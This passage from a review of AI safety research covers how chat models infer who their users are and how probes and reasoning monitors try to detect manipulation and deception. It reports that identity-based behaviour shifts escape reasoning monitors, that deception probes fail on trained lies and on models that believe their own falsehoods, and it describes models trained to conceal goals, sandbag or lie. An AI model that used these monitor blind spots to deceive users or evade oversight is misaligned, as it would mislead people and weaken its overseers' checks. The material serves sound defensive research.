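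| Other celebrities | Yes | No | About zero |
| General public | No | No | 0 (the baseline) |

The last column comes from a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behaviour. It read a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the approved list, answered yes or no, and gave its confidence, as a percentage, that it would act that way. In the other three tasks, Claude estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, graded an assistant's answer out of 10, and responded to requests that sounded harmful but might be legitimate. Claude received the same 100 or so items per task for each identity, and no task called for tailoring the answer to the user.

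### Small average shifts, and a few large ones

With the AI figures, Claude's estimated chance of solving the exam questions fell by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. On average it refused about as often as with ordinary users.

The comparison with invented colleagues shows that the name matters as well as the employer. The comparison with celebrities suggests that fame alone has little effect, but it is less reliable because the celebrities had invented Gmail addresses, and Claude sometimes doubted that the user was really the famous person. Claude was less doubtful when the address was at an AI company.

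The largest shifts were for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Claude's stated confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. The number of standard deviations is so high mostly because ordinary users' averages barely differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Claude was also 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's that way. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves.

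Some of the figures are uncertain. The drop in suspicion for Askell was 11 points with her published email address but only 3.3 with an address made up from her name and employer, and chance alone moves a person's average on this task by nearly 3 points. Zhong and colleagues also ran a pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect, so the tasks were not a random selection. The tasks they dropped mostly had clear right answers. Several detailed grading rubrics removed the gap in grades entirely, though others did not.

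Claude may state lower confidence without behaving differently. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models say they would do with what they do, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well. The confidence shifts are therefore best read as changes in what Claude tells people about itself. The borderline requests are better evidence of how Claude behaves, because they show whether it helped.

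The effect extends beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell on 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant on 16. No model showed a significant rise. When they repeated most of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the average shifts were similar, but the largest were for different people. Askell ranked 45th, and an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second. A ranking from one model therefore poorly predicts whom another will treat differently.

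### What a monitor reading the reasoning would miss

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another program read it for signs of misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues tested whether such a monitor would notice the effect of the user's identity. They had GPT-5.4-mini check 14,066 trials, taken from the identities with the largest shifts. The reasoning referred to the user's identity in 118 of them (0.84%).

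The true rate of mentions could be somewhat higher. Anthropic provides only a summary of Sonnet's reasoning, which may omit a passing mention, and trials where Claude wrote no reasoning count as having no mention. A low rate is also unsurprising if the user's identity made no difference in most trials, which is consistent with the small average shifts.

Askell's results are harder to explain away. On the dilemmas, her identity raised by 25 percentage points the share of trials in which Claude reasoned, so it must have affected Claude's behaviour in at least about a quarter of those trials. Yet the monitor flagged no more than 7% of transcripts for any combination of person and task, even counting those that only mentioned a possible test.

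When Zhong and colleagues switched off Claude's reasoning, about 80% of the shift in confidence for AI figures remained. The name seems to affect the answer mostly without going through the written reasoning, so Claude may not have been hiding anything when it left the user unmentioned. The reasoning mattered more when they told Claude that an unknown user's job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these users, Claude's reasoning referred to the user in 25% of responses, and switching it off cut the average shift from 3.82 points to 1.70. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore do better when the user's job is stated than when the model recognises the user.

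In the 24-model comparison, newer models in most families mentioned the user much less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models tested did so in under 3%. Rates also fell in the GLM and DeepSeek families. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the clear exception, at 63%. The shifts in behaviour showed no matching decline. Changes in how companies summarise the reasoning could explain part of the fall for the closed models, but not for GLM and DeepSeek, whose reasoning is available in full. The comparison covers only one famous person, however, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

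Suppose a station's assistant tells ordinary travellers the wrong gate to keep them in the café, but is honest with anyone it recognises as a railway inspector. A monitor could catch it if it wrote "this is an inspector" in its reasoning. But if recognition worked the way it seems to in Claude, without being written down, the reasoning would look unremarkable with both travellers and inspectors. Tests with made-up travellers would still expose the lie, but not if the assistant misled only particular people. Zhong and colleagues found nothing like this, and describe the changes in behaviour they saw as relatively benign. They worry that the same capacity could later let a model behave well for most users and manipulate a few powerful ones.

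An auditor can look for such differences by replaying the same requests under different names, without reading the model's reasoning. This works over hundreds of requests but not for a single conversation. Judging by the noise that Zhong and colleagues report, Claude's stated confidence on a dilemma varies by about 4.5 points for reasons unrelated to who is asking. Even the 5-point drop for Askell would therefore be hard to spot in one answer.

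To find out what happened in one conversation, someone would have to look inside the model, perhaps with one of the decoders trained to answer questions about the user. Zhong and colleagues did not read internal states, so it remains unclear whether Claude has a user model that identifies Askell and uses it to adjust its answers to her. Her name might instead make Claude draw on text about AI safety, which often doubts that models behave as they claim, and this could lower Claude's stated confidence without any prediction about what she believes or wants.

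### When an inference about the user changes the answer

Zhong and colleagues gave the model the user's identity. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to study what happens when a model has to infer something about the user instead. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot as they normally would, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then had two models explain political topics with and without a participant's conversation history. The participants rated how well each explanation reflected their views and how accurately the model had inferred those views.

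GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The explanations moved 0.25 to 0.5 points towards a participant's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views accurately. This would happen if the inferences shaped the explanations. But the same participants rated both, and someone who feels understood may see more of their own views in an explanation. Accurate inferences were also presumably more common for participants who had discussed politics, whose words the model could echo without inferring anything.

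The same study found a kind of flattery that doesn't seem to depend on a user model. When asked for personal advice, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation that contained nothing about the participant. Summaries of the user, like the "memories" that chatbots store, had a larger effect on some other models, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the summaries or the full conversations.

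A model can also write down an inference about the user and then not act on it. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, describes tests in which the system prompt was wrong about the user. In one test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the prompt described the user as a young child, but the user wanted to discuss investments, a wife's maternity leave and a drop in household income. In its reasoning, the model identified the user as an adult but still planned to explain the finances "in kid terms, with a positive spin". In another test, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and the model identified the mismatch and changed its answers. Only seven scenarios with this model finished, which is too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

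DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned an inference about the user that hardly affected the answer. Claude presents a monitor with the opposite problem, because its reasoning usually omitted a user identity that did affect the answer.

### Can chat models predict what the user will say next?

A model can recognise a name or infer someone's politics without being able to predict how the user will respond to its words. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested a simple version of this ability in 11 open models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. They had each model answer a question and then write the next message as the user. Another model judged whether that message reacted to the answer, as a complaint or a request for clarification would.

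At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word fragment, accuracy on school maths problems in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but the share of genuine reactions stayed near zero. Often the model just repeated the original question. When the models could also pick less likely fragments, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen reacted genuinely 22% of the time.

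These rates probably understate what the models can predict. After a correct answer to a maths problem, a real user may move on to another question, which the test counts as a failure. When the researchers cut off the end of each answer, giving the user an obvious reason to reply, GLM-4.7's rate on the maths problems rose from 1% to 55%. Chat models also get little practice at writing the user's side, so a model might anticipate the user's reaction while writing its own reply but be unable to write that reaction when asked. The rates could also overstate what the models can predict, because a message can count as genuine without resembling what any particular user would have said.

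Training can make the prediction both better and easier to read. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft an answer, write a prediction of the user's reply, and revise the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. A larger model played the user, and they used its replies to the drafts as the correct predictions. They compared the trained model with a version that went through the same steps and received the same rewards, but never trained on the replies. The scores, out of 100, measure how many words the predicted and actual replies share.

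| Task | Trained on replies | Not trained on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 19.7 | 14.0 |
| Coding | 43.8 | 12.8 |
| Writing | 35.8 | 15.8 |

Rewarding good results therefore did little to teach the model to predict its user. Training on the replies also slightly improved the model's work, raising its maths score from 77.8% to 79.6%, a gain of about one standard error.

This method is the closest chat-model equivalent of Cicero's value filter, which recalculated what the recipient would do after each candidate message. The user never sees the predicted replies, but a developer could log them and check which objections the model predicted before it changed a draft. As in Cicero, predicting the reply doesn't distinguish a better answer from a more persuasive one, since either could produce a satisfied reply, though the training rewards did depend on getting the task right. Zeng and colleagues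 haven't yet tested the method with people, whose replies may be much harder to predict than a simulated user's.

### Recognising another model

Sometimes the other party is also a language model. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models a piece of text and asked which of five model families had written it. They report that models are best at recognising their own family. On maths solutions, for example, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying GPT text and at most 0.04 for any other family.

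Much of the apparent self-recognition could be a habit of naming one's own family. The experiment used nine models, two of them from GPT. If each wrote the same number of texts, a program that always answered "GPT" would be right in two cases out of nine and miss no GPT texts, which gives an F1 score of 0.36. The scores for Claude and Llama recognising themselves are close to this too. Accuracy was 33.8% for models released before the guesser's training data ended and 14.9% for later ones, which is better evidence of recognition.

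When the researchers told a model which other model it was explaining a maths problem to, the accuracy of weaker solvers rose by up to 10%. Telling a model its target's identity gave no clear advantage in getting the target to break its safety rules.

The result that matters most for monitoring comes from a test in which each model answered questions twice, once knowing which model would judge the answers and once without knowing. Claude's informed answers beat its uninformed ones with all five judges, and with DeepSeek judging they won 3.76 times as often as they lost. DeepSeek's informed answers did worse than its uninformed ones with three of the five. Choi, Li and colleagues interpret the wins as models exploiting a known judge's preferences. But since Claude improved with every judge, naming any judge may have changed how it writes. Giving Claude the wrong judge's name would show whether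 it was tailoring its answers to the judge it expected.

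## Probes that look for persuasion and deception

A user model is at best indirect evidence of manipulation, but other probes target manipulation directly. Some try to detect whether an argument has persuaded the listener, and others whether the speaker is lying.

### Signs that the listener is coming round

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a persuader succeeds, what personality the listener has, and whether the persuader appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, roughly 100 for each category. The researchers ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and fitted the probes to its activations.

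The researchers tested the probes on two collections of conversations. In PersuasionforGood, one person tries to persuade another to give money to charity, and the dataset includes whether the listener donated. In DailyPersuasion, GPT models play both parties. Most of the attempts in these collections succeed, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more failed ones. They then compared the probes with asking Llama the same questions.

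| Prediction | What they checked it against | Probe compared with asking Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Actual donations, or GPT-4's labels | Nearly the same at its best |
| Personality | Human personality scores | Better on extraversion, worse on conscientiousness |
| Strategy | GPT-4.1-nano's answers | Closer on most turns |

The strategy result is hard to interpret. GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a message used, so there was no reliable answer to check the probe against. The probe also learned from conversations written by a GPT model, which could make its answers resemble another GPT model's, whether or not they are correct.

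The probe for success did best when listeners usually announce their decision. In DailyPersuasion, it separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-last turn but poorly for most of the conversation before that. In the charity conversations, which average 20 turns, it peaked between turns 8 and 12. It could also label single DailyPersuasion replies with 91% accuracy without any context. This suggests that it recognises agreement the listener has already expressed, which is much easier than predicting which argument will work. It sometimes misread the listener's decision, taking "Have a nice day!" from someone who had refused as a sign of success. The comparison doesn't include a text baseline, and a classifier that only counts words might also learn to spot phrases like "I'll donate".

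The researchers flagged listeners who seemed very disagreeable or very neurotic at turns 3 to 5, and this caught a large share of those who would not donate, with few false alarms. This result looks more like prediction, but in the example they describe, the listener was already expressing reluctance at that point.

Llama processed finished transcripts of these conversations and took no part in them, so the probes show how a third party would interpret the exchange. Jaipersaud and colleagues chose this setup for convenience and expect the method to be most useful on a model while it is persuading someone. To find out what effect that model predicts its next message will have, researchers would have to read its activations before it sends the message.

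The training method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* reads the listener instead. The listener there is also a language model, so the researchers can copy the conversation at any turn, add a yes-or-no question about the listener's attitude, and calculate

belief = p(yes) − p(no)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and they average it over several questions. They discard the copy afterward, so the persuader never sees the question. This measures the listener's opinion, not the persuader's prediction of it, but it could supply the correct answers for testing a probe on the persuader.

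### A probe for the intention to deceive

The best-known deception probe reads the speaker. Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2025 and trained it on pairs of texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example pair. In both texts, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but the system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other.

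The probe receives activations only from the assistant's words, which stop five words before the end of the fact, when the sentence could still turn out true or false. These words are the same in both texts, so any difference in their activations must come from the system prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped this difference would represent the model's intention to deceive.

To score a new reply, they apply the probe to each word fragment and take the average:

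score = (1/n) · Σ (w · h_j + b)

Here h_j holds the activations at fragment j, and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. The threshold is set so that about 1% of ordinary replies would trigger a false alarm. The reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reads layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and uses 1,000 ordinary replies to set the threshold.

The probe's training data contained only simple facts, but the tests involved quite different lies. In one, a trading agent hides its insider trading from a manager. In another, a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, cite AUCs above 0.96 for these settings, which means a deceptive reply nearly always scored higher than an honest one.

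Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual word fragments, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of each reply's average score. Pooling gives long replies more influence than short ones, which may have made the threshold too low. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

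The probe also reacts to things that aren't deception, such as fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues built a version for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On one part of MASK, the probe's AUC was 0.374, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a system prompt instructs the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software faults before two fatal crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, even by telling the truth.

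### How much depends on the training prompt

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes, varying the honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the layer, and which word fragments the probe read. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, prompts accounted for 71.0%.

They also wrote prompts for sixteen particular kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and telling partial truths. The table compares the resulting probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies.

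| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair of prompts | 0.721 on average |
| Best kind of deception for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on examples from the test set itself | At least 0.993 on nine of ten sets |

Choosing the best probe after seeing the results inflates the 0.797, though the choices were fairly stable. The best probe on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The last row shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups in almost every set, but that information may not be about deception.

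Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect intent, because changing the facts made little difference and changing the prompts made a large one. These results rule out a probe that depends on particular facts, but they would also appear if the probe detected traces of the instruction, such as the tone or role that the prompt set. A model that decides to lie without any instruction might leave no such traces.

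Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a further reason for doubt. Noël studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which use a contrast similar to that in deception probes. One prompt announces a test, another suggests ordinary use, and the probe direction is the difference between the average activations for each. Noël wrote six versions of each prompt and combined them in all 36 ways, keeping the tasks the same.

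The directions were nearly identical when the prompts were the same and the tasks differed (cosine similarity 0.9995), but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the prompts differed. The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the probe's score rose with size under one pair of prompts (correlation 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variation in the score.

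If deception probes behave the same way, a lower score for a new model would be weak evidence that it is more honest than the old one. Averaging over many pairs of prompts would make the comparison more reliable, but adding more test questions would hardly help.

### Models trained to lie

Prompting a model to deceive is convenient for experiments, but the worrying case is a model that learned to deceive during training. Even without that complication, detectors sometimes transfer poorly to new kinds of lie. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and others, classifies lies by the reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail to transfer between types, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained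 on role-played lies had an AUC of 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. Some fabricate citations and deny it when asked. The "gender secret" models, like those Karvonen and colleagues used to test their decoders, respond as if every user has the same gender but deny knowing it. One uses the feminine "allée" and "contente" when it translates a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French.

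They compared the Apollo probe with three other detectors. The first is a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", the second uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the third is a language model that reads the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
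|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The language model reading the reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the model's task easier. The Apollo probe's AUC shows that it could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent, but its threshold, taken from ordinary chats, no longer separated them.

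The Apollo probe was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not be the reason it failed. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version, which makes fine-tuning a more likely explanation for its decline.

Some trained models may also not be lying. A model that has learned to deny a secret may repeat the denial automatically, or may have come to believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs are much less stable than people's and depend more on context. It is therefore hard to tell whether a new prompt has made a model lie, play a role, or change its beliefs.

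Any probe of this kind has trouble with a speaker that believes its own false statements. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a version of Mistral 7B that knowingly lies with one that believes its rationalisations. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the liar 96% of the time and the believer 21% of the time. It flagged the original, honest model 33% of the time, so it did not distinguish the believer as more deceptive than an honest model.

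### More data and larger probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results on several of the same model organisms. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources, using larger classifiers that can combine information from many layers and word fragments. In most of the training examples, the lie contradicts something stated earlier in the text. They then tested whether the probes also caught lies that contradict only what the model itself has learned.

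Eight model organisms each denied both their own hidden goal and goals they didn't have. On five of them, the probes distinguished the lies from the honest denials with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997. AUCs were lower for the two gender-secret models (0.81 and 0.83) and lowest for a model that underperforms at maths (0.63), though Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that this model didn't always believe it had that goal. In simulations where an agent secretly carried out a second task, the best probes slightly outperformed language models that monitored its actions, with an AUC of 0.987 compared with 0.977.

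These results suggest that small training sets and simple probes caused at least some of the earlier failures. But for the hidden goals, the probes had little or no advantage over the simpler method of asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and recording how likely it was to admit to lying. Asking had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The main probe results also rely on adding a question after the reply, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The question may cause the model to judge its reply for the first time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how a question can create the state it seems to uncover. In the experiment, two open models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". For each model, every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state. When asked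 what they had chosen, however, the models gave answers spread across all ten options, so they could not have been remembering a choice. A judgement made after the reply can still be useful to a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew it was lying as it wrote.

One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms recommends a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a 2% false alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when free-tier users asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free-tier users. An auditor who tested only the free tier would therefore find neither the behaviour nor an internal sign of it.

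### Probes in production

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but they look for misuse by users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. The probes use Gemini's activations to estimate whether a user's request would help with a cyberattack. They add very little computation, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

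Long inputs were the main difficulty. If ten word fragments out of 10,000 are harmful, an average over all of them barely changes. Kramár and colleagues tried several alternatives, including one called MultiMax:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activations at fragment j, and each v_k is a direction the probe has learned. Because MultiMax takes the highest value along each direction, a short harmful passage counts just as much in a long document as in a short one. The researchers trained the probe on short texts because training on long ones takes far more compute.

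They also combined a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Flash judges the rest. With Flash judging 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

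McKenzie and others developed another practical probe in 2025, which Bajwa and Poesio describe as detecting high-stakes conversations, where a model's actions could have serious consequences. A request to help design a park would score low, and one about a dam that might fail would score high. The probe performed about as well as language models fine-tuned for the task, using up to a million times less computation. But it measures the stakes of the situation, which are the same whether or not the assistant is honest.

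A developer training a deception probe would probably have few real examples of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained with few such examples on MASK with Llama 3.3 70B. When the training set had one to ten dishonest replies, including 340 honest replies instead of only as many as there were dishonest ones raised the AUC of the best probes by an average of 0.055.

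It is less clear whether AI companies read internal states to check their own models for deception. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on Gemini's replies to future research. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote that the leading monitoring methods read text, and urged developers to add probes. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used descriptions of the model's activations, but the case described there concerned replies in the wrong language. It remains an open question whether the safety tests reported in the system cards for 2026's models used internal readings to check for deception or manipulation.

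### What the speaker knows and what the listener will believe

Most of these deception probes look for a state of the speaker, such as knowing that a statement is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes target statements the model believes to be false, not deceptive intent or misleading truths.

Suppose a station's assistant knows that the Windsor train has moved from Gate 12 to Gate 10. The table shows how the assistant can say something it knows is false without expecting the listener to be misled, or vice versa.

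| What the assistant writes | Does it believe the statement is false? | Does it expect to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "It leaves from Gate 12", to a trusting traveller | Yes | Yes |
| "It leaves from Gate 12", to a colleague who has read the notice | Yes | No |
| "The Windsor train usually leaves from Gate 12", to a trusting traveller | No | Yes |

A perfect falsehood probe would flag the lie to the colleague, which fools nobody, but not the remark about the usual gate, which could make the traveller miss the train. A monitor could catch that remark only by reading what the assistant expects the traveller to conclude. Cicero's value filter came close to this, but it predicted the recipient's actions rather than their beliefs.

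Reading the speaker's plans doesn't fill this gap. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examines deceptive agents that promise to cooperate and then don't. Usually they had planned to break the promise, but sometimes they chose to cooperate and the game randomly reversed their move. A probe separated the two cases with an AUC of 1.00, while a classifier given the agents' messages scored 0.65 and one given the details in the prompt scored 0.76. However, there were only 25 accidental cases, and the probe read the activations when the agent chose its move, so it may have detected only whether the agent chose to cooperate. A reading taken while the agent wrote its promise would be much better evidence of an intention to deceive.

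*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reads an agent's activations before the decision and finds that they help predict whether the agent will deceive. But its labels are based on what the agents did, so the paper cautions against treating the signal as direct evidence of intent.

Shkolnikov's study comes closest to connecting a lie with the listener's beliefs. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each played a trading agent that had acted on a confidential tip about a merger. The agent's manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information. In one version, the prompt said that Amy knew only what the agent reported. In the other, she had already learned about the tip. Before each model picked an answer, Shkolnikov measured how strongly it favoured the one that concealed the tip.

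When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, as one would expect if the models took account of whether a lie could work. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

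Another, simpler explanation is that the version in which Amy knows about the tip mentions the tip one more time, which alone could make the truthful answer more likely. A useful control would be to tell the model that somebody other than Amy had learned about the tip. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs, but it was inconclusive.

Even if the effect is real, Shkolnikov measured answer probabilities and did not look for Amy's beliefs in the activations. None of these studies measures both the speaker's knowledge that a statement is false and its expectation of what the listener will believe. Karvonen and colleagues' decoders could read an assumed gender from models similar to the gender-secret models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes could partly detect that the gender-secret models' denial was false. Running both on one model would show what it assumes about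 its user and that it is lying about the assumption, but not whether it expects the user to believe the lie.

Amy's case could be extended to test that. Researchers could train a probe on other stories to detect whether a character knows something, then apply it to the trading agent's representation of Amy just before the agent answers. If they swapped that representation between the two versions and the preference for concealment switched too, the model would be using its representation of what Amy knows to decide whether to lie. A falsehood probe on the same reply could then test whether the model also represents its answer as untrue.

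## What a flag for manipulative intent would have to measure

If researchers could read both what a speaker believes and what it expects its listener to believe, they could tell when it expects to mislead someone. But people also expect to mislead others when they plan a surprise party or haggle over a price. To flag manipulation without flagging these cases, a monitor needs a definition that separates them, and the existing definitions conflict.

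### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ingredients in earlier definitions:

- **Incentive:** the system earns more reward in training if it changes what a person thinks or does.
- **Intent:** the system seems to reason or plan about how its behaviour will serve some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence them.
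- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues see difficulties with all four. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and one with random weights could in principle manipulate someone by luck. A definition without intent would count accidents, such as a harmful reply that a chatbot tries once at random during training. But intent is hard to establish, because formal tests of it tend to require knowing the system's goals and its model of the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools might reveal both. A model of the listener would be one part of that world model.

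Carroll and colleagues regard covertness as probably essential to manipulation. They class influence that a person knows about and accepts as persuasion, and influence that a person knows about but doesn't accept as coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that this ties manipulation too closely to covertness, and gives guilt trips as an example. The objection seems right. Carroll and colleagues describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, which a guilt trip rarely does, so an obvious guilt trip is neither persuasion nor coercion in their terms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on the hidden goal, and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see.

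People also disagree about whether manipulation is always harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, mostly through inertia. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say that bypassing someone's judgement harms them whatever the result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that manipulation always involves "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to reason, and may also cause "outcome harm" if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

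Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulating someone doesn't have to involve giving them false beliefs.

### Deception and intention in causal models

Ward and others proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and apply. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if three things hold:

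1. The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
2. The listener believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The speaker does not believe the claim.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. An enemy sees the army's choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for choosing the action that suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak.

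If the enemy attacks only armies that retreat, a weak army scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. The enemy then holds off, just as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and in this sense it believes that the army is strong. We can test whether the army intended to prevent the attack by asking what it would do if the enemy would hold off regardless. Retreating would then score 3, so the army would retreat. It was therefore defending in order to prevent the attack.

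Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this test of intention. Let π be what the agent does, π̂ an alternative, U its score and Y some outcome. The agent intended Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held at the value π would give it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. In other words, the alternative becomes at least as good once it is certain to bring about the same outcome. This separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he wouldn't start the fire. If the car were going to burn anyway, he still would, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

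One can also apply the test without knowing an agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. The method can mislead, however, because a change to the prompt can alter more than the outcome it is meant to guarantee. In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

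### Four measurements

These definitions suggest four things to measure. For a claim that matters to the listener, let b(m) be the probability that the agent expects the listener to assign to the claim after message m, and let p be the probability that the agent itself assigns to it.

1. **Prediction:** what is b(m) for each message the agent could send?
2. **Gap:** how far is b(m) from p?
3. **Dependence:** would the agent still choose its message if the listener were going to end up with the same belief whatever it said?
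4. **Objection:** would the listener object if they knew what the agent was doing and why?

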